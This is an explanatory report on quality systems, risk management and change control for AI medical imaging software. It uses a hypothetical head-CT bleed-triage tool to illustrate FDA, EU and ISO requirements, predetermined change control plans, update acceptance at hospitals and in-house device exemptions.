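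The safeguard checks the DICOM header, the data stored with each medical image, before the network processes the scan. The table shows how this check appears in the records.

| Step | Content | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | If slice thickness is missing, outside 0.5–2.5 mm or inconsistent with the slice positions, the software returns no score and shows "Not analysed: slice thickness" | Software requirements |
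| Design | The check is a separate part that runs before the network | Architecture |
| Unit test | Thicknesses of 0.4, 0.5, 2.5 and 2.6 mm, a blank value, and a scan with mixed values | Unit test report |
| System test | A 5 mm scan with a known bleed goes in; the reading list shows the message and no result | System test report |
| User test | Radiographers and radiologists see the message and say what they would do | Usability and validation reports |
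| Information for users | The supported range, and a warning that "not analysed" does not mean "normal" | Instructions for use |
| Figure to watch | Rejected scans as a share of scans received | Surveillance plan |

The check cannot catch every case, because some headers are wrong. If one thick scan in 50 gets past it, the expected harm from this route falls to about one in 2.5 million scans, which is within the manufacturer's limit. (In the EU the manufacturer cannot simply stop there, because the MDR requires it to reduce risks as far as possible without spoiling the balance of benefit and risk.)

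However, ISO 14971 also requires the team to assess whether a safeguard creates new risks, and this one does. The check rejects 49 of every 10,000 scans, and about five of those show a bleed. If rejected scans join the routine queue, all five wait, including three that the tool would have flagged without the check, so the safeguard makes things worse.

The team therefore adds a second requirement: the software must place rejected scans near the top of the reading list, with the message attached. This adds little burden, since the tool already flags about 1,350 scans in 10,000. The remaining risks are that a header is wrong, a hospital's reading list does not display the message, or staff ignore it. The manufacturer can test the display at installation, but it depends on the hospital for the rest.

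After release, the rejection rate should stay near 0.5%, which is two or three rejections a week at a hospital that sends 500 scans weekly. Eight or more would happen by chance in only about one week in 235, so eight is a reasonable trigger for a phone call to the CT department. A sudden rise usually means that someone has changed a scanning protocol or a routing rule. The tool may be just as accurate on the scans it accepts, but it now covers fewer patients. A lasting fall to zero also deserves attention. One week without a rejection is common, but four in a row would be very unlikely unless the hospital had fixed its routing or the check had stopped working.

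### Where trained models fit badly

The header check suits IEC 62304 well because a programmer wrote the rule and a tester can try every boundary. But the network's behaviour comes from data, and no document states the rule it applies.

Training data is the first difficulty. ISO 13485 requires design inputs to be complete, unambiguous, and able to be verified or validated. A collection of 20,000 labelled scans does not meet that description, yet a labelling error can affect the product as much as a programming error. The practical solution is to write data requirements that specify which hospitals, scanners, ages and slice thicknesses to include, how many scans must show each type of bleed, who labels them, and what happens when two experts disagree. The manufacturer then gives the data set a version number and controls it like code. It also has to keep each patient's scans in either the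 training data or the test data, never both, or the test will overstate accuracy.

Accuracy requirements for the network have to be statistical, because every tool misses some bleeds and would fail a requirement such as "The software shall flag bleeding". A better requirement specifies a minimum sensitivity, a population and a degree of certainty. For example, it could require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 85% on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. A tool that flags 46 of 50 bleeds has a sensitivity of 92%, but it fails because the interval runs from 81% to 97%. If it flags 276 of 300, the sensitivity is the same, but the interval runs from 88% to 95% and the tool passes.

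The team has to set such criteria before testing. Otherwise, according to the final draft of ISO/TS 24971-2, test results could influence the choice of criteria. The draft also separates these criteria from the limits for acceptable risk. A tool could reach its target for overall sensitivity and still pose an unacceptable risk because it misses most bleeds of one dangerous type.

Testing components separately is also less informative for a neural network than for a physical test kit. Geaney, O'Reilly and colleagues (2023) point out in *Translation of tissue-based artificial intelligence into clinical practice* that the maker of a physical kit can verify each component as soon as its design is final. A developer can run a neural network's layers separately, but learns little from this about whether the network will recognise a bleed. The word "validation" also causes confusion. Machine-learning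 engineers often use it for choosing between candidate models during development, whereas in ISO 13485 it means showing that the finished device meets users' needs. An auditor who asks for the validation report should check that it covers validation in the ISO 13485 sense.

The third difficulty is maintenance. When a programmer corrects the header check, the team can identify which other parts the change might affect and retest those. Retraining can change every weight, so the score of any scan may change, including scans the old version handled correctly. The team therefore has to repeat the whole accuracy test and compare the old and new versions case by case. It also needs new test data from time to time, because developers who keep retraining until the results on one test set improve are in effect fitting the model to that set.

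A single problem report about a missed bleed does not prove a fault, because a tool with 90% sensitivity will miss one bleed in ten even when it works as specified. It is more useful to check whether the misses have something in common, such as a scanner model or a type of bleed. This makes the trend analysis in IEC 62304 more important for AI than for ordinary software. Drift might not produce any complaints, so a maintenance process that relies on reports can miss it. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to collect information actively after release, which gives a better basis for monitoring.

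### Standards meant to fill the gap

Most of the new documents add to the three standards and do not replace them. This was their status in early December 2026:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| BS/AAMI 34971 and AAMI TIR34971 | Applying ISO 14971 to machine learning | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | The same subject, as international guidance | Published in June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system for organisations that develop or use AI | Published in 2023; voluntary |
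| EN 18286 (prEN 18286 as a draft) | Quality system for the EU AI Act | Published in July 2026; in the EU's Official Journal since October |
| IEC 62304, second edition | Software life cycle, including AI software | Committee draft |

The British Standards Institution (BSI) and the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) wrote the first of these together. AAMI (2023) reported that the FDA had recognised the 2022 report from which the guide derives. According to BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971*, the partners hoped from the start that the guide would become the basis of international guidance. ISO/TS 24971-2 has now built on it, so a manufacturer starting a risk file today should probably use the ISO document.

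That document adds no requirements to ISO 14971. *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the testing and certification organisation NSF, identifies the document's table of hazards, sequences of events and possible safeguards as the most useful part. NSF also expects risk plans to cover how often the manufacturer checks for drift, what prompts retraining and when to return to an earlier version. But the guidance rarely explains how to measure these things. It mentions drift thresholds and sample sizes without developing either, so the team for the head-CT tool would still have to work out its own numbers.

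ISO/TS 24971-2 also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF says this boundary is not clear-cut, because some products use such a model only to sort cases into categories. The guidance suits the head-CT tool well, but a supplier of software that drafts radiology reports would need other guidance.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation governs its AI work. Both hospitals and manufacturers can use it. It is not specific to medical devices, and certification is not evidence that a particular tool is accurate.

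EN 18286 has more legal weight. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, wrote it to support Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that they adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the European Commission listed it in the Official Journal on 14 October. A provider that follows a listed standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Article 17 will not apply to most device makers until August 2028, and device makers already run a similar system, so CEN-CENELEC's announcement *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates the effect on them when it says the standard "changes everything".

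Manufacturers do not need a second quality management system. The public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), uses medical devices as its example of an industry that can build the new requirements into existing ISO 13485 processes. The law firm CMS adds that the existing system must include all of the new standard's controls. It also notes that the draft defines quality as regulatory compliance and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than customer satisfaction. For the head-CT tool, the main additions might be checks for unequal performance between patient groups. The draft covers data management in less than a page, so a manufacturer will need other standards for the detail.

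### The second edition of IEC 62304

The version of IEC 62304 in force is the 2006 edition with its 2015 amendment. An earlier attempt at a second edition was withdrawn around the start of 2022, and sources disagree about when the current one will be published. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, a vendor's page, gave 12 August 2026 as the publication date and reported that the final-draft stage had begun in May. A later version of the page changed the date to late 2026 at the earliest.

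The Johner Institute gave a very different account in July 2026, reporting that the working group had received just under 1,500 comments on its first committee draft and was preparing a second. It therefore considered a final draft unlikely before 2028 and said publication might slip to 2029. The standard's publisher supports the later dates, having set 2028 as its target in an April business plan (IEC, 2026). Manufacturers should therefore keep working to the current text and be wary of anyone selling an urgent transition.

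The drafts would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour, with level I corresponding to class A and level II to classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). They would also widen the scope from medical devices to health software in general. A summary from Qualio, a supplier of quality-management software, lists new planning requirements for AI and a required architecture at both levels. Some of this may change, and the Johner Institute reports that German experts are discussing whether manufacturers could keep the distinction between classes B and C within level II.

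The new edition would not solve the main problem with trained models. According to the draft scope in *Medical device software*, on BSI's website, the standard applies to software with machine learning but excludes data quality and the validation of behaviour that emerges from training. According to a note, training data has its own life cycle, for which users are referred to other sources. The second edition would therefore cover the code around the head-CT network in more detail, but evidence that the network finds bleeds would still have to come from elsewhere.

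### What an FDA inspection examines

On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced its old inspection method with a new one based on ISO 13485. The FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), the manual for its investigators, divides the quality system into six areas:

- change control;
- design and development;
- management oversight;
- measurement, analysis and improvement, which includes complaints and CAPA;
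- outsourcing and purchasing;
- production and service provision.

Investigators also look at, when applicable, FDA rules on reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions; reports of corrections and removals; device tracking; and unique device identifiers.

The depth of an FDA inspection depends on the company's inspection history. If a manufacturer has never been inspected, the investigator works through a fixed list of topics that includes design inputs, verification, software validation, complaints, and corrective and preventive action. If it has an acceptable record, the investigator must cover at least one topic from each area. In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, approved auditors inspect companies on behalf of several countries' regulators. The FDA does not carry out routine surveillance inspections of companies enrolled in the program, but it can still inspect them for a specific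 reason.

Investigators choose topics and records according to risk. Before the visit, they read injury reports, recalls and complaints, and on site they use the risk management file to decide what to examine. If a hospital had complained that the head-CT tool passed a 5 mm scan as normal, an investigator could start with that complaint, find the hazard in the risk file, and ask for the requirement, the test report and the record of any later change, which would make a missing link easy to spot.

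NSF's *FDA QMSR* (2026) explains that investigators can now also ask for internal audit reports, supplier audit reports and management reviews, which the previous rules shielded from routine inspection. It would be a mistake for companies to respond by writing blander audits, because an audit that finds no problems is of little use to the company and may not convince an investigator.

An inspection examines the manufacturer's quality management system more than the accuracy of its product. For devices that need premarket approval, the FDA's route for the highest-risk products, investigators should under the manual limit their formal design observations to how well the company applied its procedures. They refer doubts about the design's safety or effectiveness to the FDA's reviewers. The manual also does not list training data or drift as topics. An investigator could examine both under design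 inputs, feedback or data analysis, but might choose other topics, so a clean inspection is weak evidence that a model still performs well.

Kimberly Trautman, a former FDA official interviewed in *QMSR is Live* (Al-Faruque, 2026), expected the rules to be harder for small companies that sell only in the United States, because they have less experience with the standard's demands on management, suppliers and risk. Trautman also warned that many of the staff the FDA had trained as ISO 13485 specialists had left in the previous year, and that generalists might have to do more of the inspections. A manufacturer should therefore be ready to explain its test data and acceptance criteria to an investigator who has never inspected an AI product.

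## Controlling changes to the AI software

The maker of the head-CT tool will want to change it after release to fix faults, support new hardware or detect more bleeds. Any of these changes can alter which patients the tool flags, even if the neural network stays the same.

| Change | What can happen | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| New decision threshold | Scores stay the same but flags change | Recalculate sensitivity, specificity and flag rate from stored scores |
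| Retrained network | Any score can change | Full accuracy test and a scan-by-scan comparison with the old version |
| New operating environment, such as another graphics processor or a cloud server | Small rounding differences, slower results, failed scans | Run the same scans in both environments and compare scores, speed and errors |
| Support for another scanner model | Lower accuracy on the new images | Accuracy test on scans from that model |

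### From request to release

Suppose several hospitals complain that the tool misses small bleeds at the back of the brain, and the developers propose retraining it with more examples. The change goes through seven steps:

1. *Request.* Someone records what should change and why, with the complaints attached.
2. *Impact analysis.* The team lists the requirements, software parts and instructions that the change could affect. For example, a threshold of 0.5 may no longer suit the retrained network.
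3. *Risk update.* The team looks for new hazards. A more sensitive network might raise so many false alarms that real bleeds wait longer in the urgent list.
4. *Regression test.* Testers check that everything that worked before still works, including the header check and the reading-list message.
5. *Approval.* Named managers compare the results with limits that the team set beforehand, and sign or refuse.
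6. *Release.* The company gives the version a new number, archives the old one and installs the update, preferably at a few hospitals first.
7. *Notice to users.* Hospitals learn what changed and how it affects their work.

During the impact analysis, the team should also decide whether the change needs a regulator's permission, because the answer affects what evidence the team has to collect.

### When a change needs a new application

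If a device reached the US market through a 510(k), the manufacturer must file a new one for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and for any major change to the intended use. For devices with premarket approval, the test is stricter and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Improvements count too, so retraining the head-CT network to find more bleeds would normally require a new 510(k). A security patch that leaves every score unchanged normally would not, but the manufacturer must still document it in the quality system.

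A company that retrained its network every year could therefore need a new application every year. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer's application for the device includes a plan describing future changes to it. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

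The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). It follows the December 2024 guidance of the same title, and both versions describe the same three-part plan. The August version covers labelling, quality-system duties and the changes that still need an application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The details that follow are from the December version, so a manufacturer should check the exact wording against the August one.

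### What a PCCP has to describe

The first part, the *description of modifications*, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "improve the algorithm" would be too vague. The manufacturer also has to state how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether people or software will make the change. The agency will consider plans for automatic updates, but it advises companies to discuss them early and set firm boundaries. Such updates remain unusual, and manufacturers generally lock their AI devices after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on regulating medical AI that changes over time.

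The *modification protocol* is the longest part, and it has four components:

- **Data management.** The protocol specifies which patients, hospitals and scanners the new data will come from, how experts will establish the reference standard, and how the company will keep test scans away from developers. Test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. If the company plans to reuse a test set, it should explain how it will stop developers from learning too much about it.
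- **Retraining.** The manufacturer states what will prompt retraining, such as a certain number of new scans or an observed drift, and which parts of the software may change.
- **Performance evaluation.** This component sets the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance limits. If a new version misses a limit and the company cannot resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release the change.
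- **Update procedures.** The manufacturer explains how it will install the update, inform users, revise the labelling and monitor the device afterwards.

The FDA wants the company to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Comparing it only with the most recent version would let small losses add up. If each update were allowed to lower sensitivity by 3 percentage points, five updates could reduce it from 90% to 75% and still pass every test.

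In the third part, the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits of each change against its risks, including unintended bias. The manufacturer also considers how the changes affect each other and the combined effect of making them all.

### What users should learn about an update

Under the guidance, the company should state in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised PCCP. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data supporting it and the device's current performance. It should not describe planned changes the company has not yet made, because users could think the device already includes them. Devices that must carry a unique device identifier need a new identifier for each new version.

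The FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider whether users can read the new labelling before they install an update, whether they can opt out, and whether there is a plan for returning to the previous version. These are only suggestions, so they do not give hospitals a right to refuse or reverse an update.

### Changes that fall outside a plan

Changes under a PCCP must stay within the device's intended use, and generally within its indications for use (the patients and conditions it is for). In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, which closely resembles the head-CT tool, software moves chest X-rays with a suspected misplaced feeding tube up the reading list. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it for higher sensitivity and support more X-ray machines without a new application. The manufacturer then trains the software to find collapsed lungs as well, with equally good results,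 but this change needs an application because the plan does not mention it. The head-CT company would also need an application to add skull fractures or extend the tool to children.

A planned change can also fall outside the PCCP if the company departs from the protocol. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new application. Selling a device that deviates from its plan would generally break US law, and changing the plan usually requires another application. A PCCP does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

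### An example plan for the head-CT tool

The figures in this plan are invented, and a real one would be much longer.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the network at most twice a year, with the same design, inputs and purpose; reset the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Trigger | 5,000 newly labelled scans, or a confirmed fall in sensitivity at three hospitals |
| Test data | 400 scans with a bleed and 1,600 without, from eight hospitals that supplied no training data |
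| Reference standard | Two neuroradiologists, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Sensitivity limits | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval at least 85%; lower end of the interval for the change from the original version no worse than −3 points |
| Specificity limit | Lower end of the interval for the change from the original version no worse than −2 points |
| Subgroup limit | Measured sensitivity no more than 5 points below the original for any main type of bleed or scanner manufacturer |
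| First release | Five hospitals, with the old version running in the background for 2,000 scans |
| Rollback condition | Restore the old version if the bleeds that only it flagged outnumber those that only the new version flagged by eight or more |

Suppose the company retrains the network for the first time, so the original is also the most recent version. The original flags 360 of the 400 bleeds in the test set and the new version flags 368, so sensitivity rises from 90% to 92%. The new version catches 18 bleeds that the original missed, but it misses 10 that the original caught. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.6 to +4.6 points, which is within the limit. The interval would be wider, from about −2 to +6, if each version were tested on a separate set of 400 bleeds instead of the same scans. The interval for the new version's own sensitivity starts at 89%, which also passes.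 Specificity falls from 95% to 94.5%, and the interval for that change, −1.4 to +0.4 points, passes too.

But the test set includes 80 thin subdural bleeds, where blood forms a layer between the brain and the skull. The original version flagged 64 of these and the new version flagged 58, a drop of 7.5 percentage points. The new version therefore fails, even though it finds more bleeds overall. The company records the failure and keeps selling the original version.

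A good model will sometimes fail a strict subgroup limit by chance. The two versions disagreed on ten of the 80 subdural bleeds. If they were equally good, a loss this large would occur about one time in 18. The company could add training examples and try again with new test scans.

If a later version passes and goes to the first five hospitals, radiologists there review every scan on which the two versions disagree. At the rates above, this would be about 70 of 2,000 scans, 14 of them with a bleed. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would still meet the rollback condition about 3% of the time. The company does not base the rollback decision on flag rate, because flag rate also depends on the patient mix.

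### A real update under a PCCP

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, which analyses chest CT to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the images. Version 2 added a second type of neural network that also uses age, sex and a breathing measurement, and it reverts to version 1 when this information is missing.

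The team, which included people from the manufacturer, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 cases of the disease and version 1 found 34. Specificity was 88.0% for version 2 and 86.6% for version 1. The interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, well above the plan's limit of −10. This is good evidence that the update did little harm, but it does not establish that version 2 is better.

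The limit was also loose for a tool that started with a sensitivity of 41%, since a 10-point drop would mean missing almost a quarter of the cases it used to find. The 300 patients came from the trial that had supported version 1's authorisation. They were not in the training data, but the company already knew how version 1 had performed on them.

### Faster updates or weaker review?

Supporters of PCCPs argue that repeated applications delay improvements. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns of significant bottlenecks without them. Repeated applications may also reduce safety, because a company that has to file one every time it retrains a model may leave the model in use after its accuracy has fallen.

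The argument against this approach is that the FDA approves the method before any results exist, and the manufacturer then judges its own results. The agency does not intend to re-examine changes made this way when the company next files an application, so limits that were too generous at the start could affect several versions of the software. FDA inspectors may not look at the test records either.

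Outsiders can check little of what is in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, scored the public summaries of 34 radiology devices with PCCPs on how fully they described the plans, and the average was 5 out of 8. The summaries did not describe continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would prompt retraining. Companies can keep commercial details confidential, so the full plans may contain both, but a hospital choosing a product cannot tell. The preprint recommends making standardised public reporting a condition of authorisation, which seems reasonable because a PCCP lets companies skip later reviews.

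Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues found PCCPs for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026). According to Eglovitch's news report, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026), they called this a possible missed opportunity and concluded that unidentified barriers remain.

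*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher radiology count for 2024. It lists plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised that year (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. The preprint's count allows for at most 12 radiology devices in 2024, because 22 of its 34 are from 2025. Inconsistent FDA records may explain part of the difference, as the preprint found that the FDA's database and the device summaries disagreed for nine of the 34.

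All three studies count plans rather than updates, so they cannot show whether PCCPs get better software to patients sooner, or whether updates made under them cause more errors than updates the FDA reviews individually.

### Planned changes in the EU and elsewhere

The EU's AI Act has a similar but much less detailed provision. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but changes planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as one. Once the high-risk rules apply to medical devices in August 2028, the head-CT company could put its retraining plan in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed such a plan must be. One notified body might accept "periodic retraining on new data", while another might want numerical limits like those in the example.

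The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has no direct equivalent of the FDA's predetermined change control plan. Manufacturers handle changes through their quality system and their notified body, so a change that the AI Act allows in advance might still need review under the MDR. A company that sells in both markets may support different versions in American and European hospitals, in which case any complaint has to include the version number.

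Regulators are trying to align their approaches to predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles in 2023, and IMDRF completed an international document on 6 August 2026. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the IMDRF document requires planned changes to stay within the software's original intended use and acknowledges that PCCPs make the first review more complex. Some countries may allow minor changes to a plan without a new authorisation.

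### The lung-nodule update

Even an authorised update can disrupt a hospital's work. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a tool that counts and measures lung nodules on chest CT. Soon after an update, discrepancies appeared in the number and size of the nodules it reported. An internal audit compared the old and new versions on scans that both had analysed. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the sizes differed enough to alter follow-up.

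The first figure is less alarming than it looks because a patient can have many nodules. If the versions disagreed independently on 15% of nodules, they would differ on at least one nodule in 80% of patients with ten nodules. The 20% matters more, because doctors use nodule size to decide whether a patient needs another scan or a referral. A nodule measured as 8% wider also has a volume about 26% larger, so a stable nodule could seem to have grown only because the software changed between scans.

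The College does not name the product or give the number of scans. It also does not report what the update was meant to change, whether the supplier had warned the hospital, whether any patient was harmed, or which version was more accurate, so the new version may have been the better one. The case is good evidence that an update can change patients' care, but it does not show how often this happens.

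A hospital can reduce this risk by using the new version to remeasure a patient's earlier scan before judging growth. The FDA's questions for manufacturers include whether they will rerun old patient data on the updated model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences.

### Accepting an update at the hospital

Hospitals need to know about an update before it arrives, but they should not assume that the supplier will write to them. Among the PCCPs that included a notification plan, Eglovitch found that the most common method was changing the labelling or instructions (70%), which busy staff can easily miss. Only 30% used direct correspondence, and 18% used release notes.

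Advance notice therefore belongs in the contract. Reasonable terms would be:

- 30 days' notice of any change to the network, threshold or operating environment, with less for urgent safety fixes;
- release notes and a test copy of the new version during that period;
- the right to postpone an update that is not urgent;
- access to the old version for at least 90 days afterwards.

These terms are harder to get for a cloud service that updates all its customers at once, so it's best to ask about them before buying. The release notes should give sensitivity and specificity for the old and new versions, results by scanner and type of finding, the source of the test data, and any known problems, because a radiology department can learn almost nothing from a claim of "improved performance".

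The next step is to run both versions on the same recent local scans, with the new one in shadow mode. Suppose the head-CT department uses 1,000 scans. The old version flags 135 and the new one flags 150, including 10 flagged only by the old version and 25 flagged only by the new one. A radiologist reviews only those 35 scans and finds one bleed among the 10 and four among the 25. The new version therefore finds three more bleeds than the old one and raises 12 more false alarms.

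This comparison takes about an afternoon and is mainly useful for catching large problems, such as a doubled flag rate or a group of scans that the new version rejects. It cannot reveal bleeds that both versions missed, and a result of four against one could easily be due to chance.

Someone with authority should then accept, postpone or refuse the update in writing, giving the test results and any conditions. The College's list of software inventory details includes the current version and the year it was installed. Departments should also record the exact date, because the year alone is not enough to tell which version analysed a particular patient's scan.

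The hospital's own IT changes need the same check. Before moving the tool to a new server, staff should confirm that the manufacturer supports that server. They should also run a fixed set of scans through the tool before and after the move. The scores should match apart from small rounding differences.

Before a new version goes live, the department should test how it would return to the previous one. Reinstalling the old software may not be enough if the update also changed a database or the connection to the reading list. If the old version has a security fault that the update fixed, it may be safer to switch the tool off and read scans without it until the supplier has a corrected version. Either way, staff need to know which results came from the withdrawn version so they can recheck any that affected a patient's care.

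## Running a quality system for software built in the hospital

Some hospitals write their own AI software, usually because no company sells what their patients need. The hospital then has to do the manufacturer's work as well as the deployer's. It specifies the tool, assesses the risks, tests and releases each version, handles complaints and decides when to withdraw the tool. A hospital may have one data scientist, an interested doctor and a medical physicist with other duties to do this, whereas a company has regulatory and quality staff.

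Hospitals easily underestimate the work. *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* (Sendak, Vidal and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine accounts from seven institutions and uses the term "ghost work" for the unseen labour of fitting AI into a hospital. In one account, a University of Wisconsin team spent 15 months modifying a fall-prediction model as it moved from research data to live use. In another, a Stanford team needed 115 hours, about three working weeks, to audit two models used in planning end-of-life care.

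### The EU exemption for in-house devices

Article 5(5) of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) exempts a device from most of the regulation, including approval by a notified body, if a health institution both makes and uses it. The safety and performance requirements in Annex I still apply, and the hospital has to meet every condition in Article 5(5).

Suppose a hospital treats children who have a shunt, a tube that drains excess fluid from the brain. When a shunt may be blocked, the radiologist checks a head CT scan to see whether the ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain) have grown. The hospital wants to build a model that outlines the ventricles and calculates their volume, because in this example every product on the market is validated only for adults.

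| Condition in Article 5(5) | What it means for the ventricle model |
|---|---|
| (a) No transfer to another legal entity | The hospital may run it at all its own sites but not give it to a neighbouring hospital |
| (b) An appropriate quality management system (QMS) for making and using it | Procedures for both the developers and the radiology department |
| (c) A documented reason why no equivalent product meets the patients' needs | A market search showing that the available products exclude children |
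| (d) Information for the authority on request | A named person who can explain why the hospital built it and how staff use it |
| (e) A public declaration | A web page that identifies the hospital and the model and explains any Annex I requirement it does not fully meet |
| (f) and (g) Documentation of design, manufacture and performance, and measures to make sure the device matches it | Records of the data, code and tests, and a control that allows only the approved version to run |
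| (h) Review of clinical experience, with corrective action | Regular checks of how often radiologists redraw the outline |

The article also excludes manufacture on an industrial scale, and member states can restrict particular types of in-house device.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member states' representatives, explains these conditions in its *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), which is not legally binding. The guidance excludes devices that a hospital makes purely for financial reasons, so avoiding a licence fee would not justify building a copy of a commercial head-CT tool. If a suitable product appears on the market later, the hospital should start moving to it. A hospital that writes no code also has to meet Article 5(5) if it decides as an institution to use an adult head-CT tool on children, because it has changed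 the tool's intended purpose.

The MDR does not define an "appropriate" QMS. As a guide, MDCG suggests Article 10(9), which lists what a commercial manufacturer's system must cover. MDCG's own examples include management responsibility, risk management, performance data, traceability and monitoring. It does not require hospitals to get a certificate. MDCG has been revising the guidance, and the Council of European Dentists (2025) commented on a draft, so hospitals should check for a newer version.

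An Article 5(5) device needs no third-party assessment, so it probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices. A hospital-built tool for emergency triage could still fall under the Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the pending reform of device law, would loosen several conditions:

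- A hospital could transfer its device to another health institution if public health or patient safety justified it. Both would have to keep the device traceable, and the recipient would report incidents back.
- The documentation would only have to show that the device meets Annex I, without describing how and where the hospital made it.
- Once a hospital learned that a product on the market met its patients' needs, it could keep making and using its own device for up to ten years.

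Ten years is a long time for an AI model because scanners and patients can change several times in that period. The proposal would drop the market condition for laboratory tests, but not for imaging software. It would also replace the list in Article 10(9) with a general duty to run a system proportionate to the device's risk and type, giving hospitals less guidance on what "appropriate" means. The current conditions apply until the reform becomes law.

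### The United States and Great Britain

US law has no direct equivalent of Article 5(5). The FDA's quality-system rules cover only devices meant for commercial distribution, so a hospital that uses its own model only on its own patients can argue that they don't apply. FDA registration rules also exempt licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. Similarly, under the agency's guidance on mobile medical apps, a doctor can share a home-made app within a group practice without becoming a manufacturer, as long as the doctor doesn't promote it to doctors elsewhere.

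These exemptions are for practitioners, and it is unclear how far they protect a large hospital system. The exclusion for decision support software does not cover the ventricle model, because the model analyses images. A US hospital should therefore get legal advice before using the model clinically, and again before sharing it with anyone outside the hospital.

In England, a hospital that develops its own health IT has to meet both DCB0129 and DCB0160.

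### Utrecht: a sleep monitor and a laboratory standard

University Medical Center Utrecht built Sleep Well Baby, a model that uses vital signs to predict whether a premature baby is asleep or awake. Nurses can then postpone non-urgent care, such as nappy changes, while the baby sleeps. *A Perspective on a Quality Management System for AI/ML-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Bartels, Dudink and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hospital introduced the model in its neonatal intensive care unit under Article 5(5). The developers had tested its predictions against trained students' observations.

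The hospital was legally both manufacturer and user, so it divided the work between departments. The digital health department acted as manufacturer. As internal subcontractors, the IT department supplied the server, and clinical physics extracted the vital signs and displayed the results at the bedside. The intensive care unit was the user. Written procedures and service agreements set out each department's obligations to the others.

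The neonatologist in charge, advised by a data scientist, defined the intended use and acceptance criteria and cleared the tool for use. The hospital repeats this clearance at set intervals and after events that could affect performance, such as an incident, a power failure or a new release of supporting software. Developers have to review each other's changes before release, and record the versions of code and data. The hospital also set up a helpdesk for faults that don't affect patients directly, while those that do go through the unit's existing incident procedure.

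The monitoring dashboard tracks the share of requests to the model that are valid and the proportions of sleep and waking that the model predicts. The hospital does not regularly measure the babies' sleep in any other way, so it cannot routinely check the model's accuracy. A fall in predicted sleep could mean that the babies are sleeping less or that new equipment has changed the vital-sign readings.

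Bartels and colleagues found that ISO 13485 and IEC 62304 concentrate on the manufacturer and give less attention to the user. They turned to ISO 15189, the quality standard for medical laboratories. A laboratory puts blood into an analyser that it usually bought from a company, and it has to show that the results are reliable enough for patient care. A hospital does much the same when it puts patient data into AI software. ISO 15189 covers agreements with suppliers, the introduction of new equipment, staff training and checks of competence, all of which a radiology department could adapt. (The clause numbers in the paper predate the standard's 2022 edition, which has a different structure.)

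The comparison with a laboratory has limits. A laboratory can run a control sample of known concentration through the whole analyser. A radiology department that reruns stored scans through the ventricle model tests the software but not the CT scanner. A new scanner setting could therefore degrade new images without changing the results for the stored scans. ISO 15189 also doesn't cover the manufacture of devices, so MDCG does not accept it alone as a sufficient system for laboratory tests made in-house, and Bartels and colleagues combine it with IEC 62304.

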